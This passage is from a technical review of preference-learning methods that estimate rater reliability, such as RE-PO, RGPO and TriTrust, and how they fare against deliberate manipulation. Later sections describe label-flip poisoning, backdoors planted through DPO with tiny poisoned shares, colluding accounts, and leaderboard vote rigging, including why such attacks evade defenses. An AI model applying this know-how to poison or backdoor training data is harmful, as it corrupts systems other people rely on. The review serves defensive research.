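Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model whose probabilities already match the true preferences. In practice, the model has to learn those preferences from the unreliable raters, which is the main difficulty. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to rely on the wrong labels.

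RE-PO also works with losses other than DPO's. It computes p by applying the logistic function to the loss for the reversed label minus the loss for the reported label. For DPO, p equals the Bradley-Terry probability.

### What produced RE-PO's gains

The largest reported gains came from experiments that didn't estimate each rater's reliability. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on preference data built from UltraFeedback prompts. These datasets don't identify raters, so RE-PO estimated one reliability for all the labels. RE-PO was therefore equivalent to Copas's likelihood with a flip rate learned during training. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares each response with a reference response. The win rates are length-controlled to correct for the judging model's preference for long answers.

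| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 40.8 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7 | 41.3 |
| rDPO | 28.1 | 37.3 |
| Hölder-DPO | 30.1 | 39.3 |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5 | 44.1 |

RE-PO also improved three other training methods (IPO, SimPO and CPO) on both models, although label smoothing sometimes did better. With CPO on Mistral, for example, label smoothing reached 28.5 and RE-PO 27.6.

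The seven-point gain on Mistral depended on the settings. When Cao and colleagues changed the starting reliability from 0.9 to 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the win rate dropped from 35.5 to around 31, only two to three points above DPO. They used the best values in the main experiments, so tuning may account for part of the gain.

The test of rater-level reliability used MultiPref, a dataset of human judgments with identifiers for 227 raters. It added no errors to the labels and compared RE-PO only with plain DPO. With RE-PO, the length-controlled win rate rose from 28.8 to 31.8 for Mistral and from 36.7 to 41.1 for Llama, and a second judge model gave similar improvements. This is good evidence that RE-PO helps on real, inconsistent labels. But the test didn't include a version of RE-PO that estimates one reliability shared by all raters. That version had already improved results on the other data,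 so the test doesn't establish that distinguishing between raters contributed to the gains.

A third experiment tested the accuracy of the reliability estimates. Cao and colleagues gave one or two simulated raters separate copies of UltraFeedback, used GPT-4o's labels as the reference and added errors at controlled rates. The estimates closely followed the true reliabilities, including when one rater's reliability stayed constant and the other's fell. However, each simulated rater labeled the entire dataset, far more than a real rater would. On MultiPref, where the true reliabilities are unknown, most estimates were close to 1 and a minority were much lower. The estimates near 1 moved even closer to 1 when the starting value for estimation was higher, so the labels alone didn't determine the estimates.

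### RGPO settles the votes before training

When several people have judged the same pair, a developer can estimate their reliability without the network. Huang and colleagues do this in RGPO (ICML 2026). They use EM to jointly estimate the overall frequency of each true preference and each rater's three-by-three table of answer probabilities. They then take the most probable true preference for each comparison and discard the comparison if that preference is a tie.

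The tables also supply a reliability score for each rater, the average probability of a correct answer across the three possible truths. RGPO uses these scores to measure how far the raters agree. It ignores votes for a tie, weights the others by reliability and computes the entropy H of the resulting split, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even one. The comparison's DPO loss is then multiplied by

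½ [1 + tanh((1 − H)/λ)]

With four equally reliable raters and the default λ = 1, this weight is 0.88 for a 4–0 vote, 0.59 for 3–1 and 0.50 for 2–2. An evenly split comparison that stays in the data therefore has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons with four votes each, and on 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2. Both datasets contain real human judgments, with no errors added. The baselines were DPO, SimPO and IPO trained on the unweighted vote. Across both datasets, two language models, three training methods and three measures, RGPO improved 32 of 36 results, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. The gains varied widely. On MultiPref, the length-controlled win rate rose from 35.6 to 38.3 with DPO on Llama-3-8B, and from 73.1 to 80.1 with SimPO on Qwen2.5-7B. On HelpSteer2, SimPO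 reduced Llama's raw win rate from 31.6 before preference training to 12.3. RGPO raised it to 25.6, still below where it started.

Removing one component at a time suggests that the inferred labels matter more than the weights.

| Training of Llama-3-8B on MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the unweighted vote | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8 | 42.5 |
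| Inferred labels only | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 |

The inferred labels also discard more comparisons as ties than the unweighted vote does. On MultiPref, the vote tied in 12% of comparisons and RGPO in 29%, so RGPO trained on 19% fewer comparisons. That would explain why each pass through the data took 19% less time. The improvement may therefore come from dropping contested comparisons instead of from estimating which raters are reliable. Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with a filter based on the raters' stated confidence, which reached only 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, but that filter removed just 4% of the individual votes. A fairer test would have dropped as many comparisons as RGPO did, starting with the most evenly split.

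RGPO's reliability scores for the MultiPref raters averaged 0.65, while RE-PO put most of the same 227 raters close to 1. The two methods measure different things, so a developer can't apply one cut-off for "unreliable" to both. RE-PO doesn't necessarily count it as an error when a rater picks the slightly worse of two similar responses, because the Bradley-Terry model already allows for such choices. RGPO's score depends partly on how raters use ties, so a rater who always identifies the better response but never reports a tie would score only 0.67.

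### TriTrust learns whom to invert

Neither of these language-model studies included raters known to be inverted, but *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) did, in preference-based reinforcement learning for simulated robots. An expert compares two recorded stretches of behaviour, a network learns a reward from the comparisons, and the robot learns to maximise that reward. The paper's method, TriTrust, uses the Boltzmann-rational model but replaces the fixed item score with the network's total reward for a stretch of behaviour. Each expert has a reliability multiplier, called trust, which should become negative for an inverted expert.

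TriTrust updates each expert's trust together with the network, and on average these updates move a random expert's trust towards zero. It also rescales the trusts so that the largest has a magnitude of 1, and further reduces the influence of experts with small trusts on the reward. In an ablation without this extra reduction, performance levelled off at a much lower return because random experts kept distorting the reward while their trust was still falling.

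Because the Boltzmann-rational model has a sign symmetry, the reward's starting values are critical. Hosseini and colleagues compared starting at zero everywhere with starting at large random values. They ran simulations with four experts, 200 runs per setting, and measured how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction.

| Experts | Large random start | Zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
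| 3 reliable, 1 inverted | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 inverted | 62.5% | 0% |

If the reward starts at zero, every expert has equal weight in the first update, so the larger group determines its direction. With a large random initial reward, the experts who happen to agree with it are trusted more, whether or not they are reliable. DPO avoids this problem because its margins normally start at zero.

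For the robot experiments, Hosseini and colleagues simulated four experts who each labelled different pairs, so TriTrust could compare the experts only through the shared network. One of the four gave either inverted or random labels. The baselines were PEBBLE, which treats all labels alike, and RIME and MCP, which handle bad labels without using the expert's identity. With an inverted expert on a task called Sweep-Into, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time. RIME succeeded roughly half as often, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. On a running task, TriTrust's return was about 800, compared with 570 for the best baseline. The differences were smaller when the unreliable expert labelled at random.

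A consistently inverted expert can be more useful than a random one. With 500 comparisons on a walking task, training on feedback from two reliable experts, two random experts and one inverted expert produced a return of 533. Replacing the inverted expert with a third random one reduced the return to 263. The advantage appeared in three of four such pairs of groups and disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

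These are the clearest gains from estimating rater reliability, but the baselines were at a disadvantage because they had no information about who supplied each label. One experiment on the walking task included a competitor with this information, a version of TriTrust that used Crowd-BT's probability of a correct report in place of the signed trust. Its return levelled off at about 850, compared with about 950 for TriTrust, and later became unstable. This suggests that knowing the expert's identity helps with either model, though one mix of experts isn't enough to say which model is better in general.

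### Which kinds of bad rater the studies included

The studies with real people added no errors, and the studies with known errors used simulated raters.

| Experiment | Raters | Errors added |
|---|---|---|
| RE-PO on UltraFeedback prompts | Not identified, one shared reliability | None |
| RE-PO on MultiPref | 227 real | None |
| RE-PO, test of the estimates | 1 or 2 simulated | Synthetic errors at controlled rates |
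| RGPO on MultiPref | 227 real | None |
| RGPO on HelpSteer2 | Real, not identified | None |
| TriTrust on robot tasks | 4 or 5 simulated | One or more experts random or inverted |

None of these studies used real malicious raters. Some of MultiPref's raters may have been careless, but nobody has established which ones, and we can't tell from a better language model whether the method identified them.

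Each simulated expert in the robot experiments also behaved the same way on every comparison. Hosseini and colleagues tested an inconsistent expert in a simulation without a robot, where one of four experts inverted each answer with a fixed probability. At a probability of one half, the learned trust was close to zero, and at one quarter it was slightly positive. TriTrust correctly stopped treating the expert as inverted, but because it gives each expert a single trust value, it also discards much of the information in that expert's honest answers.

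### How many labels each rater must supply

A close comparison reveals less about a rater than a clear one. Suppose that the true margin m is known. Let p = σ(m), and let q be the probability under Crowd-BT that the rater chooses the better response. From n labels at this margin, the standard error of the estimated reliability is about

√(q(1 − q)/n) / (2p − 1)

The table shows how many labels bring this error down to 0.1 for a rater whose true reliability is 0.8.

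| True margin | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 408 |
| 1 | 108 |
| 2 | 34 |
| 3 | 22 |

These numbers are optimistic because the network also has to estimate the margins. MultiPref has 41,844 votes from 227 raters, an average of 184 each, so a typical rater there supplies enough labels if the comparisons are reasonably clear. But some raters supplied very few. Huang and colleagues found a group with reliability scores below 0.4 and attribute these scores mainly to a lack of data, so a developer who removed the lowest scorers would mostly remove people who had given few labels.

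RE-PO handles such raters more cautiously because its estimates move gradually from a common starting value. With α = 0.1, the starting value still has 73% of the weight in the estimate for a rater who has appeared in only three batches. In effect, RE-PO treats a new rater as average until their labels indicate otherwise. The drawback is that a prolific rater's estimate depends mostly on the last 20 or so batches that include them, so it doesn't make full use of a long record.

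Ordinary users of a chatbot may supply even fewer labels than paid raters, and a company can't easily ask several of them to judge the same conversation. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user responses from two models of unequal quality. An attentive user should prefer the stronger model more often than a user who clicks at random. If attentive users choose it with probability μ, a user with attentiveness a chooses it with probability

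½ + a(μ − ½)

Their EM algorithm estimates attentiveness from these choices, without using the prompts or responses. They simulated 400 users with 50 labels each, removed the least attentive fifth and trained a model with DPO on the rest. The table gives its win rate against the model before training. The second column is the standard error the formula gives for a user with a = 0.75, and the last column shows the result of filtering by true attentiveness.

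| μ | Standard error of attentiveness | All users | Filtered by estimate | Filtered by truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 0.27 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | No information | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped even with a standard error of 0.27, so rough estimates can be good enough to remove the worst users. When the two models were equally good, users' choices could not be used to measure their attentiveness, and filtering had no effect. All the careless users in this simulation chose at random. Representing users who invert their choices would require negative values of a, which the formula does not allow.

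### When nobody recorded who the rater was

Without identifiers, RE-PO uses one shared reliability, the average of the raters' reliabilities weighted by how many labels each gave. Suppose 80% of labels come from raters with a reliability of 0.95 and 20% from raters with a reliability of 0.1. The shared reliability is then 0.78. If the model gives a reported choice a probability of 0.3, the posterior is 0.60 for every rater. With identifiers, it would be 0.89 for a label from the first group and 0.05 for one from the second. A shared reliability can still reduce the weight of labels that conflict with the model, but it gives two labels with the same margin the same weight, whoever supplied them.

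HelpSteer2 lists up to six votes per comparison without naming the raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list as a rater. They obtained reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70. The positions also differed in their average scores and in the gap between the two responses' scores, which they take as a sign that the positions carry useful information. But many people may share a position, and its reliability is then an average over all of them. A bad rater whose votes are spread over all six positions would lower each average slightly and keep about as much influence as anyone else.

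A method can also let reliability vary by comparison instead of by rater, so it needs no rater identifiers. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's judgment is likely to match their true preferences, given their limited knowledge and time. In a setting where mismatches were likely, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

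## How well do these methods hold up against deliberate manipulation?

Most tests of robust methods flip labels at random, which does much less harm than flipping labels that someone has chosen. Suppose 10,000 labels cover 50 topics evenly, and 80% of the labels on each topic favour the better response. Flipping 60 labels at random changes about one label per topic and lowers the preference from 80% to 79.6%. If an adversary flips 60 correct labels on a single topic, each response to that topic is left with 100 labels. Flipping one more, for a total of 0.6% of the dataset, makes the worse response win.

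Random flips are also easier to find because they leave most labels on similar comparisons correct. A model can learn the right preference from those labels and then predict the opposite of the flipped one. The simulated bad raters in earlier tests were similarly easy to recognise. For example, none of the spammers Shejole and colleagues added answered honestly on most comparisons.

### A good record hides a few false labels

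A rater who manipulates labels on only one topic still earns a high reliability score from honest work on the others. Suppose a rater has a reliability of 0.9 on ordinary comparisons but reverses their usual answers on one topic, which makes up 5% of their labels. Their average reliability is still 0.86. If the model gives one of the false labels a probability of 0.3, RE-PO's formula gives a 0.72 chance that the label is correct, compared with 0.79 for a rater who is honest on every topic. The false label has 86% of the influence on training that it would have if it came from the honest rater.

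A developer could estimate a separate reliability for each topic, but this leaves few labels per estimate. The average MultiPref rater gave 184 labels, or about nine per topic if there were 20 topics. At a true margin of 2, nine labels give a standard error of about 0.2, which is precise enough to catch someone who inverts every label on a topic, but not someone who inverts a third of them. The developer must also guess which topics a manipulator would care about, and needs enough labels from honest raters on each topic to establish the correct preference.

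### Accounts that vouch for each other

Methods in the Dawid-Skene tradition treat agreement between raters as evidence of accuracy, which is justified only if raters make their mistakes independently. A small calculation shows what happens when they don't. Write each answer as +1 or −1, and let a = 2 × accuracy − 1 for each rater. If two raters err independently, the average product of their answers is c₁₂ = a₁a₂. Three raters who judge the same comparisons therefore reveal their own accuracies, up to an overall sign:

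a₁² = c₁₂ c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose one of three raters is honest and right 90% of the time, and the other two are accounts run by the same person. The two accounts always give identical answers, which are right 75% of the time. The average product of two raters' answers is 1 for the two accounts and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for either account and the honest rater. The formula then estimates accuracy at 100% for both accounts and 70% for the honest rater.

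Additional honest raters can expose the deception. If a second honest rater with 90% accuracy judges the same comparisons, applying the formula to one of the accounts and the two honest raters gives the account's true accuracy of 75%. The same account appears perfect in one group of three and 75% accurate in another, which couldn't happen (beyond chance variation) if everyone erred independently. But this check needs several raters on the same comparisons, and most preference datasets have only one rater per comparison. In that case, methods such as RE-PO compare each rater with the neural network instead, but colluding raters who supply many of the labels on a topic also help to train that network.

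### Flips that follow a feature

Flipped labels can also mislead a method without any rater-level pattern, if the flips depend on a feature of the responses. Luo and colleagues simulated this for RW-DPO, which lowers the weight of labels that conflict with the fitted model's predictions. In their linear model, the true preference is a direction in feature space. They made flips more likely on comparisons where an irrelevant feature was large, as might happen with a rater biased by that feature.

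These flips weakened the estimated preference but did not change its direction when the features were normally distributed. With skewed features, they also turned the estimate towards the irrelevant feature. The table shows the average angle, in radians, between the estimated and true directions for skewed features.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Copas's likelihood | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.277 | 0.250 | 0.242 |
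| 20% | 0.424 | 0.386 | 0.376 |
| 30% | 0.645 | 0.627 | 0.625 |
| 40% | 1.016 | 1.021 | 1.022 |
| Average | 0.591 | 0.571 | 0.566 |

A fit to the correct labels had an error of 0.153, or about 9 degrees, while DPO and RW-DPO averaged about 34 and 32 degrees. RW-DPO removed 28% of the excess error at a flip rate of 10%, but only 4% at 30% and none at 40%. It had the lowest average error of any method compared. All the corrections had the advantage of being tuned on clean labels.

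RW-DPO uses conflict with an initial DPO fit to assess labels, and here the flips have already shifted that fit. Its guarantee requires the initial fit to point in the right direction, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a minority of feature-dependent flips can prevent this. In their example, the flips occur exactly where the true direction and a wrong direction rank the two responses differently, so the labels on clear comparisons all agree with the wrong direction. DPO moves towards the wrong direction, and RW-DPO stays close to the DPO fit.

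An attacker may be able to shift the learned preferences by flipping only a small share of labels. If the features are symmetrically distributed, two preference directions 18 degrees apart disagree on 10% of comparisons. Flipping those labels makes clear-cut data look the same as honest data from raters with slightly different preferences, so no method can detect the manipulation from the labels alone. The language-model experiment by Luo and colleagues used only random flips, so it doesn't measure how RW-DPO handles feature-dependent flips on real text.

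### Reversed labels that go unnoticed

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when someone alters their answers. It used a procedure from psychology called choice blindness, in which experimenters secretly swap a person's choice and then ask them to explain it. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. In four of these trials, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their selection, and asked them to justify choosing it.

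Participants detected only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people detected none of their four. In 42 of the 182 undetected swaps, the participant's written justification praised content that appeared only in the response they had rejected. In another 69, it matched the response they had originally chosen. The remaining 71 justifications were too vague to match to either response. Nine of the 39 participants who detected no swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

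The experiment shows that asking raters to confirm or explain recorded choices is a weak check on whether someone has tampered with the records. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap happened after participants had made their choices. The detection rate may differ on professional platforms, which often keep both responses in view, whereas participants saw only one on the justification page. If someone did tamper with the records, a rater-level method would lower the estimated reliability of the honest rater whose answers had been reversed.

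Wu also tested 15 language models as possible replacements for human raters. After each model had chosen a response and explained why, Wu told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. The models seem to have relied on their own earlier explanations. When DeepSeek-R1 gave a choice without an explanation, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still detected the error almost every time. Openly pressing the models to reconsider was much more effective, with a median acceptance rate of 91.4% across 13 models. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer judges may behave differently.

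### Why accuracy conceals corruption

In a third experiment, Wu trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) on 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF after reversing up to half of the labels at random. Wu estimated that reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average margin on held-out comparisons for DeBERTa, and that reversing 32.6% halved it for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which a model scores the preferred response higher, changed far less. The table shows the results for DeBERTa. The last column gives the share of runs in which a statistical test detected the corruption by comparing one corrupted model with a model trained on the original labels.

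| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Detected with a clean reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 100% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 100% |

Accuracy depends only on which of the two responses scores higher. Randomly reversing fewer than half of the labels preserves that order on average but shrinks the margin between the scores. If 95% of raters prefer a response, reversing 16.3% of the labels lowers the apparent preference to 80% and the margin from 2.94 to 1.41, which is roughly the halving that Wu measured for DeBERTa. For weaker preferences, the share of reversed labels needed to halve the margin rises toward 25% but never exceeds it, so this calculation doesn't explain Gemma's greater tolerance.

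A developer who monitored only accuracy would probably miss a fall of 0.9 points, yet at that level of corruption DeBERTa had already changed its preference on 11% of the test comparisons. The tests that detect the corruption require a model known to be clean or several models trained separately, and developers usually have neither. As a real example of a persistent error, Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a dataset used in several experiments on robust methods. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

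To see how corruption affects the choice of answers, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, let each reward model pick the best and scored the picks with the uncorrupted model. Picking from more answers improved quality by 0.335 points with clean labels and by almost nothing when half of the labels were reversed. The corrupted model's scores still rose with the number of answers, so they didn't reveal the problem. DeBERTa also relied more on length as corruption increased, with the correlation between length and score rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

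Reversing 30% of labels on the comparisons with the smallest margins removed nearly all of both models' signal, while reversals on the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is surprising because a wrong label on a clear comparison has more influence under the Bradley-Terry likelihood. It also conflicts with the robot experiments of Bukharin and colleagues, where reversing the clearest comparisons ruined training, and with Yu's finding that reversals near ties did little harm. Wu suggests that reward models learn mostly from close comparisons, but the experiments don't test that explanation. Until this conflict is resolved, developers can't assume that errors on close comparisons are harmless.

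### Small amounts of poisoned data

Researchers have changed a model's behaviour with much less corruption when they deliberately chose which labels to corrupt. *RLHFPoison* (2023) corrupted 5% of the labels used to train a reward model, selecting the ones with the greatest effect. The language model trained with that reward model wrote longer answers but still performed well on safety, so safety tests alone wouldn't have revealed the change.

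The defence tested in the paper was to remove the 5% of training examples with the highest loss, similar to the trimmed logistic regression that did well in Luo and colleagues' simulations. This reduced the lengthening but made the model's answers more harmful. A likely reason is that the filter removed correct labels on difficult safety questions along with the poisoned ones, though the paper doesn't establish this.

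*Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes an attack meant to make a language model write about a chosen entity with a chosen sentiment. The attack adds a few poisoned examples to the preference data and to the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. It succeeded more than 95% of the time in many experiments. According to the paper, the added examples are hard to detect because they closely resemble the original data. The paper also investigates keeping the two datasets separate as a possible defence.

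Some attacks have worked with even smaller shares of the data. *SAFER* (2025), reviewing earlier work, reports that poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, making the model behave harmfully only when a prompt contains a trigger. It cites other work in which researchers manipulated models and got past conventional defences by flipping 0.3% of the labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) likewise reports that existing defences gave limited protection in earlier experiments. It also shows that an attacker can sometimes produce the same reward function with fewer flips than a given poisoned dataset contains, so the shares in published attacks may overstate the minimum needed.

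Some theory suggests that manipulation can be harder than this. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes an analysis by Nika and colleagues, who found that misleading a model by adding comparisons may require a large poisoned set. That result need not contradict the experiments, because changing a model's behaviour on every prompt requires outweighing a lot of honest data, while a backdoor targets prompts for which there may be almost none. Robust methods face the same problem with rare topics, where a few labels act as leverage points.

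### Votes on model leaderboards

Researchers can study manipulation on public leaderboards, which collect large numbers of real votes. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), for example, visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous responses. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the language models by the resulting scores. A high rank can bring customers and investment, so developers have a reason to cheat.

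*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated manipulation on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. Adding hundreds of votes, less than 0.06% of the total, improved a model's rank. The paper evaluated several defences and concluded that stronger ones are needed.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller public dataset of just over 100,000 votes on 55 models. Strategic votes equal to less than 2% of the data raised many models by two or three places. With votes equal to about 10%, the largest rise was 20 places, and 23 models rose by more than ten. Part of the effect came from votes on comparisons that didn't include the favoured model. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two rivals can change a third model's rank.

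Fleisig and colleagues also studied manipulation that doesn't require false votes. If a model is unusually good in one language or subject, extra prompts in that area raise its rank even when every vote is honest. Adding copies of other models can also raise a model's rank, in one case from 19th place to fourth. Combining all the methods raised a model's rank by up to 45 places. Methods that search for wrong labels can't correct these distortions, because the labels are right but the manipulator has skewed the choice of comparisons. A developer who collects preference data from open prompts faces the same risk.

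Fleisig and colleagues propose safeguards against each type of manipulation. Estimating how reliable individual voters are would require information that the public data lack. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena dataset doesn't identify voters and that one person may have cast several of the votes.

### Limiting damage without finding the flips

A developer may not need to identify manipulated labels to limit their effect. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a version of DPO that removes the comparisons on which a flip could do the most damage, whether or not anyone has flipped them. Yang, Xu and Lai study models that are linear in fixed features. If d is the difference between the features of the two responses, a label contributes (1 − σ(m))d to the parameter update, apart from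 a constant factor, and the reversed label contributes −σ(m)d. Flipping a label therefore changes the update by an amount proportional to the size of d, whatever the model has learned so far.

The damage each flip could do is therefore known before training. Flipping a label doesn't change the size of d, so a manipulator who can only flip labels can't influence which comparisons the method removes. This avoids the circularity of methods that judge labels using a model trained on those same labels.

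The developer has to supply K, an upper limit on the number of flips, and the method removes the K comparisons where a flip would have the most impact. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and K is 100. Flipping any one of 100 comparisons would have an impact of 2, and flipping any one of the others would have an impact of 0.5. Without trimming, the worst 100 flips could shift the average gradient by 0.020. After trimming, 100 flips among the remaining comparisons could shift it by at most 100 × 0.5 / 9,900, or about 0.005.

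However, trimming also removes honest information. Yang and colleagues bound the resulting harm, which is at most 0.025 in the example. This brings the total bound to 0.030, which is worse than the 0.020 with no defence. Under their general formula, the total bound with trimming is never smaller than the bound without it. Trimming can still help when the removed comparisons would have taught the model much the same as the rest, because the actual harm is then well below its bound.

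This agrees with Yang and colleagues' experiments on three preference datasets, where removal helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-impact comparisons. Reducing the weights of those comparisons instead of removing them keeps more of the honest information.

The method offers less protection on rare topics. The guarantee for the final parameters divides the gradient error by the curvature of the loss, which is roughly how strongly the data constrain the parameters. If only 10 of 100,000 comparisons provide information about a topic's direction in parameter space, the curvature in that direction is about one ten-thousandth of what it would be if all of them did. The error bound is correspondingly larger, and the method wouldn't remove comparisons of ordinary size on that topic. Extra regularisation raises the curvature but biases the model even when the labels are clean.

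### When almost half of the raters are adversaries

Other researchers limit the number of bad raters instead of making assumptions about how they behave. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) allows almost half of the workers to behave in any way, including choosing which tasks to get wrong and colluding perfectly. The others must follow a simple version of the Dawid-Skene model, in which each worker errs independently and with the same probability on every task. Under these conditions, an efficient algorithm's estimates of the workers' error rates converge to the true values as the data grow.

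This covers colluding accounts that would have appeared perfect under the formula for three raters. But the assumption about honest raters fits preference labels poorly, because honest raters make more mistakes on close comparisons and may share mistakes, such as taking a long answer for a good one. An accurate error rate also helps little against raters who mislabel only targeted comparisons, because their overall error rate is low.

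A guarantee of this kind depends on the number of hostile accounts, and one person can have many accounts. If 100 honest people take part, the guarantee holds against 90 hostile accounts but not 110, and when registration is free, the extra 20 cost a manipulator almost nothing. A more accurate algorithm can't fix this, because once hostile accounts outnumber honest ones, they can behave as a consistent honest majority would, making the honest raters look like the adversaries. The sign symmetry of models with inverted raters is a special case of this problem.

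Estimating reliability from past labels doesn't solve the problem of extra accounts either, because methods such as RE-PO treat a new account as reliable until its labels lower its estimated reliability. If a developer distrusted every new account, they would also lose the labels of honest newcomers. Identity checks, payment records and limits on registration address the cause more directly, because they make each additional account harder to create.

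### A small number of trusted ratings

Trusted ratings can replace the assumption of an honest majority. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016), Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar consider n workers who rate n items. A share α of the workers, possibly less than half, rate reliably, and the rest may behave arbitrarily and collude. The person running the project can personally evaluate a few items and wants to select almost all of the good items, with bad items making up at most a share ε of the selection.

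If β is the share of items that are good, their method needs, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

- 1/(βε²) ratings from the person in charge
- 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings from each worker

Neither number grows with n. The trusted ratings are useful because there can only be a few large groups of workers whose ratings agree with each other. If a fifth of the workers are reliable, for example, at most five separate groups can be that large, and a modest number of trusted ratings can show which group to believe.

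The number of trusted ratings needed doesn't depend on α, so extra accounts don't add work for the person in charge. They do increase the number of ratings each worker must give, which rises eightfold if a manipulator opens enough accounts to halve α. That number is already impractical in ordinary cases. With half of the items good, half of the workers reliable and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 200 trusted ratings but 160,000 ratings per worker. These are worst-case rates without their constants, so they indicate how the requirements scale but don't predict what a real project would need.

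The tolerance ε is a bigger problem for preference data. A selection with 10% bad items may be acceptable when choosing good essays, but poisoning 0.3% to 5% of the data was enough to change models in the experiments. Reducing ε to 0.3% in the example would raise the number of trusted ratings needed from 200 to about 220,000. If 0.3% of a dataset's labels were flipped, a random check of 200 labels would find fewer than one flipped label on average.

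Trusted ratings are more useful when the developer collects them on topics where manipulation would do the most harm. In the earlier example, an adversary reversed 60 of the 200 labels on one topic, which raised the share favouring the worse response from 20% to 50%. If a trusted expert reviewed a random 30 of the 200 labels, about 15 would favour the worse response, compared with the 6 expected without manipulation. A gap that large would very rarely arise by chance. This check works regardless of who supplied the labels or how many accounts they used, but only if the developer checks a topic that was manipulated.

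## Can the methods tell an unreliable rater from one who disagrees?

A trusted expert can correct a label only if the comparison has a correct answer, and often people just want different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. Methods that fit a single true score per response, such as Crowd-BT, BoRaEM, RE-PO and TriTrust, can't represent this, so they attribute lasting disagreement to the raters. For RGPO, Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that every comparison has a true preference. They describe this preference as a statistical summary of diverse judgments rather than one objectively correct answer, but that interpretation doesn't change the formulas.

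### Seven raters against three

Suppose seven raters prefer brief answers and three prefer detailed ones, and each follows their own preference 90% of the time. Nobody is careless or dishonest. Brief answers get 66% of the labels. The table shows what different models learn from these labels.

| Model | Reliability of the seven | Reliability of the three | Margin for brief answers | Predicted share choosing brief |
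|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 66% |
| Boltzmann-rational, no negative values | 1 | 0 | 2.20 | 90% |
| Boltzmann-rational, negative values allowed | 1 | −1 | 2.20 | 90% |

Plain Bradley-Terry learns a compromise closer to the majority's preference. Estimating reliability instead gives the reward that the seven raters who prefer brief answers would have produced on their own. If the model allows negative reliability, it also counts the other three raters' votes for detailed answers as votes for brief ones.

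RGPO would do much the same with these raters. It would estimate that the three report the true preference 10% of the time, so each of their votes for a detailed answer would multiply the odds that the brief one is better by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If only these three judged a comparison and all chose the detailed answer, the estimated odds would be 729 to 1 that the brief answer was better.

The agreement weights, which are meant to reduce the influence of contested comparisons, would not help. Since nobody votes for a tie, the reliability scores are 0.60 for each of the seven and 0.07 for each of the three. A seven-to-three vote therefore counts as a 95% to 5% split, and its training weight is 0.81, compared with 0.56 if the reliability scores were equal.

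Disagreement is often narrower than this, but a method that gives each rater a single reliability also reduces their weight on other topics. Suppose length decides only a fifth of the comparisons, and on the rest all ten raters favour the same answer 90% of the time. The three now match the majority's preference on 74% of their labels. In a Dawid-Skene vote, a rater's weight is the log-odds of their accuracy, which is 2.20 at 90% accuracy and 1.05 at 74%. The three therefore lose more than half of their influence even on comparisons where all ten raters share the same preference.

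Stable differences of this kind occur in real data. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traced disagreement to lasting tendencies of individual raters and to pairs of raters who consistently agreed or disagreed. If all the raters had been aiming at the same answer, ambiguous items would have accounted for most of the disagreement, but they didn't.

### Asking the same person twice

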